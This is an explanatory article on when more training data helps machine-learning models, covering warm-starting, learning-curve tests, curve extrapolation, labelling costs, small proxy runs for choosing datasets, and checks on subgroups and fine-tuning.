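Earlier researchers had found that training in stages can do harm. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained image networks on half of a dataset, then continued training them on all of it. These warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained on the full set from the beginning, but were less accurate on new images. Both groups ended up with the same data, so the difference came from the order of training. Shrinking the parameters towards zero and adding a little noise before the second stage largely removed the gap.

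Springer and colleagues place this result among studies of "loss of plasticity", a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. They note that most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on small datasets, or from reinforcement learning. Developers still routinely train existing language models on new text. These models usually train on most of their first-stage text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it than Ash and Adams's networks had with their images. That may make warm-starting less harmful, but the OLMo results show that a model can adapt poorly even after a single pass.

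Pretraining can also hurt performance when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on different amounts of Python code. Pretraining helped greatly when there was little code, but with a lot of code, small pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained only on code. The researchers call this ossification because the pretrained parameters seemed to adapt poorly to the new data.

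The studies of ossification and catastrophic overtraining made different comparisons. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, and found that pretraining hurt when there was enough target data to learn the task without it. Springer and colleagues compared longer pretraining with shorter pretraining, in a setting where general text was expected to help. A model can therefore benefit from pretraining but still end up worse if it is pretrained for too long.

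In reinforcement learning, pretraining has both hurt and helped. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which agents that first learned from recorded data ended up worse than agents that learned only from direct practice. But in one of their own tests, a maze task, agents without pretraining scored zero.

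## How can one tell whether more data will help a given model?

No general formula predicts whether more data will help a particular model, because that depends on the data, the model and any later fine-tuning. But a developer can get a good indication by training on increasing amounts of the existing data and checking whether the error is still falling when all of it is used.

### The subset test

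The developer first sets aside a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final measurements. They shuffle the remaining examples and make four training sets from the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and all of them. Each set contains the one before, so each step only adds examples. Hestness and colleagues also used sizes in powers of two. At each size, the developer searches again for the best settings, trains the network, and records its error on the training examples and the test set.

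Each repeat needs a new shuffle as well as a new random seed, because the smallest subset may happen to contain unusually helpful examples. Viering and Loog suggest plotting the sizes on a logarithmic scale, since a linear scale can hide small but real gains. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the three smaller runs together take less time than the full run.

| Pattern at the largest sizes | Likely cause | What to try |
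|---|---|---|
| Training and test error are close together and both too high | The model is too small or poorly trained | A larger model or better settings |
| Training error is low; test error is much higher but still falling | Too little data | More data or stronger regularisation |
| Test error has levelled off, and a larger model does not lower it | Wrong labels, or inputs that lack the necessary information | Checking a sample of mistakes by hand |
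| Error is low on held-out data from the training source but high where people will use the model | Distribution shift | Data from the place of use |

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes the first pattern: if both scores settle at a poor value, more data won't help much.

These patterns can be ambiguous. A large network can memorise wrong labels, so label noise may produce the same low training error and high test error as a shortage of data. A language model trained for a single pass over its data predicts each piece of text before training on it, so its training loss is close to its test loss whether or not it has enough data. In that case, comparing models of different sizes is more informative.

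The test also applies only to more data of the same kind. To test data from a new source, the developer needs to add a trial batch of it to the existing data.

### Fitting a curve

Suppose a classifier's test error is 0.200 with 10,000 examples, 0.170 with 20,000 and 0.1475 with 40,000. The first doubling lowers the error by 0.030 and the second by 0.0225, or 0.75 times as much. If the drops keep shrinking by that factor, the next is about 0.017, which gives an error of 0.131 at 80,000. All the drops still to come add up to

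0.0225 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …) = 0.0675,

so the error approaches a floor of 0.1475 − 0.0675 = 0.08. The full curve is a power law plus that floor:

error(n) = 0.08 + 0.12·(n/10,000)^−0.415.

A small measurement error greatly changes the estimated floor. The table shows the effect of changing the last measurement by 0.0025, a quarter of a percentage point.

| Error measured at 40,000 | Predicted error at 80,000 | Floor | Examples needed for an error of 0.12 |
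|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1450 | 0.124 | 0.02 | 93,000 |
| 0.1475 | 0.131 | 0.08 | 141,000 |
| 0.1500 | 0.137 | 0.11 | 428,000 |

Measurement errors of this size are common. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error at this error rate is about 0.0036, although part of it cancels when every network is tested on the same examples. The prediction for the next doubling of the data is still useful, but the error floor is almost unknown.

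The choice of formula matters too. The exponential curve

error(n) = 0.14 + 0.12·0.5^(n/10,000)

passes through the same three points exactly, yet it predicts almost no further improvement. Viering and Loog cite a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in only 13. Three points therefore can't show which formula is right. A fourth measurement at 80,000 would help, because the power law predicts 0.131 there and the exponential 0.140.

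Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, ran into the same difficulty with real images. Their ImageNet classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but the estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. When they started from only a tenth of ImageNet, the curve that predicted accuracy best would have led them to collect about 4.5 million images, five times as many as the classifier needed.

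The other three curves usually led to collecting too little data. Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the real target. In simulations, they calibrated that margin on CIFAR-10 and then collected about 1 to 2.5 times the minimum data needed on the other datasets. With a single round, the same margin sometimes led to collecting more than 20 times the minimum.

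### Is another doubling worth the money?

In the example, suppose that each new label costs $0.50, that the classifier will handle a million cases, and that each mistake costs $4.

| Increase in examples | Cost of labels | Predicted drop in error | Value of avoided mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 80,000 | $20,000 | 0.0169 | $67,500 |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | $40,000 | 0.0127 | $50,600 |
| 160,000 to 320,000 | $80,000 | 0.0095 | $38,000 |

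Each doubling of the data costs twice as much as the last and is worth a quarter less, so the third loses money. The most profitable stopping point is about 135,000 examples, where one more label costs as much as it saves. Training costs and delays would lower that number, and delays can be long. Lucas and colleagues estimate that outlining the cars in 100,000 driving images takes 170 to 460 days of labelling time.

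The first $20,000 could instead pay an expert to check the 40,000 existing labels. The earlier formula for random label errors implies that correcting them all would multiply the dataset's value by 1.56 if 10% are wrong and by 2.78 if 20% are. Doubling the dataset would multiply its value by 2, so correcting the labels is the better way to spend the money when more than about 15% of them are wrong.

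That assumes the expert finds every mistake for the price of a new label. Suppose two more people, each with the same 20% error rate, label every example and the majority decides. The error rate falls to 10.4%, which multiplies the dataset's value by only 1.7, whereas spending the same money on new examples would triple it. Relabelling becomes more attractive when the inputs themselves are expensive, such as medical scans, or when the mistakes are systematic, so that more data would not average them out.

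The test labels also need checking, because part of the apparent error floor may come from mistakes in them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier has a measured error of 5%.

The developer can also train a larger model on the same subsets to judge whether it would be a better investment than more data. Comparing the models at several subset sizes helps because their learning curves can cross. Viering and Loog describe a study that compared logistic regression, a simple linear method, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, and the more complex trees did better on large samples. A larger model also costs more to run with each use, whereas the developer pays for labels only once.

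### Curves that change shape

Progressive sampling uses a learning curve to save computation. The developer trains on larger and larger subsets and stops when the curve is nearly flat. This works well if the curve has a simple shape, but the developer can stop too early if the error is about to fall again after a peak like those Loog and Viering describe.

Some curves are also flat at the beginning. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that performance often stays close to its starting level before it follows a power law. Someone who tested only small subsets could wrongly conclude that more data does not help.

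*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws smoothly, so the slope can change along the curve. The paper reports accurate extrapolation, usually with few joins. With enough joins, though, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence about how more data will affect performance. The formula also can't predict a bend that has not yet affected the measurements.

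### Can small models choose data for large ones?

Developers of large language models rarely have enough compute to compare datasets on full-size models, so they train small models on each candidate dataset and assume the ranking will hold at full size. Small models take far less compute because training compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and training tokens grow in proportion. *Small-Scale Experiments* estimates that one run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

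Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, using 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the better one for a small model was also better for the largest. With 150-million-parameter models, which took roughly 2% of the largest model's compute, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the other 60 or so pairs, choosing a dataset based on the small model's results would have been a mistake.

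Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit curves to results from several model sizes, and none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A ranking at one size cannot show when one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but fitted curves have their own errors. Noise limits both approaches. For some datasets, the largest models' accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between random seeds on most tasks.

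Small models gave useful rankings for easy science questions but almost none for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On some tests, measuring the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer worked better than counting how often it chose that answer. On two programming tests, this raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) adds that a task's scores may improve regularly with scale in one setup but not in another.

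Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this can favour the wrong dataset, because developers tune a large model's settings to its data. In one of their tests, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a web dataset and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

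Small models give a more reliable ranking of datasets when they are trained with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but their ranking depends mostly on how closely the training data matches the test data and less on the training settings. In one study of 23 datasets, the lower rate raised the correlation between small models' rankings and those of a larger, tuned model from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The largest models had a billion parameters, and no run repeated any data.

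*Small-Scale Experiments* instead tunes small models much more thoroughly. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. One appeared with 64 combinations, and with 256 it accurately predicted the results of larger models. But the paper compares model designs on fixed data and warns that the method may not work for comparing datasets.

### Carrying repetition from small runs to large ones

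Short trial runs can mislead when one source is scarce, because they repeat it fewer times than the full run would. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of medical text and plans to make it 20% of a 10-billion-token run. The model will train on each medical token 20 times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, it would train on each one only 1.25 times, so a much larger medical share might look best. The developer can restore the 20 repeats by also cutting the medical text to one-sixteenth of its size.

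In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this correction by mixing about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with one-sixteenth of the full run's tokens misestimated the best share of web text by 0.85 without the correction and 0.10 with it. For a model with 30 million parameters, however, the correction raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Extrapolating from uncorrected trials of several lengths also came close for the largest model, but this used 19% or more of the full run's tokens.

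Zhou and colleagues used the same model size in the trial and the full run. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, varied the size and found that the best number of passes changed too. Repeated passes over 100 million tokens of mathematics and code made up 80% of each run, and web text made up the rest. At 50 million parameters, 16 passes gave a slightly lower loss than 8. At 80 million, 8 passes gave a loss 0.10 lower than 16, with half the training tokens. At 520 million, the loss with 8 passes was about 0.5 lower, and it was lower in all 12 paired runs.

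This reversal fits the earlier evidence that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed amount of text. Wang and Kanamori used it to shortlist how many passes to try at a larger target size. For each of seven numbers of passes, they measured how far the loss was above the lowest loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. They then extended each trend to the target size and kept the three most promising numbers. On both medical papers and court cases, the shortlist included the best of the seven at 200 million and 520 million parameters.

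At 520 million parameters, training with the best number of passes on the shortlist gave a loss 0.85 lower for medical papers and 2.49 lower for court cases than training with the number that had been best at 80 million. Those gaps are probably larger than a careful developer would see, because every run used a weight decay of 0.1, which is weak for heavily repeated data. Wang and Kanamori estimate that testing only the shortlist would take 65.6% less compute than testing all seven options at full size. Predicting a single best number was riskier. For mathematics and code, a simple formula chose 4 passes at 520 million parameters when 8 were better.

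Rankings of filters can also reverse with scale. For example, unfiltered web text overtakes filtered text only in large models with enough training. Small runs can still predict results very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But small runs alone cannot establish that a result will carry over, so the paper concludes that researchers must check it with larger runs. A practical compromise is to eliminate weak candidates with small runs and test the last two or three at an intermediate size.

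### Checking groups, sources and the fine-tuned model

A model's average error can fall even as the model gets worse for some of the people who use it. Suppose 2% of test cases come from a rare group. Extra data lowers the error from 0.14 to 0.12 for everyone else but raises it from 0.30 to 0.40 for that group. The overall error still falls, from 0.143 to 0.126. A random test set of 10,000 contains only about 200 cases from the group, so even this large rise would be barely distinguishable from chance. The developer needs to collect extra test cases from small groups and plot a separate learning curve for each.

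Sources need separate checks for a similar reason. In the chest X-ray study, adding data from a second hospital often lowered accuracy for the worst-served patients. Adding sources one at a time, and testing on each separately, can reveal which one lowers accuracy. Separate tests can also show when small runs are unreliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that, at the usual learning rate, rankings from small and large models had almost no correlation, or a negative one, in many kinds of text.

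If the developer plans to fine-tune the model, the comparison should include fine-tuning. The OLMo-1B checkpoint with the most pretraining was the better base model but did worse on some tests after fine-tuning. The developer should fine-tune each candidate on the same data, tune the learning rate separately for each, and then test both the new task and the older abilities that the model should keep.
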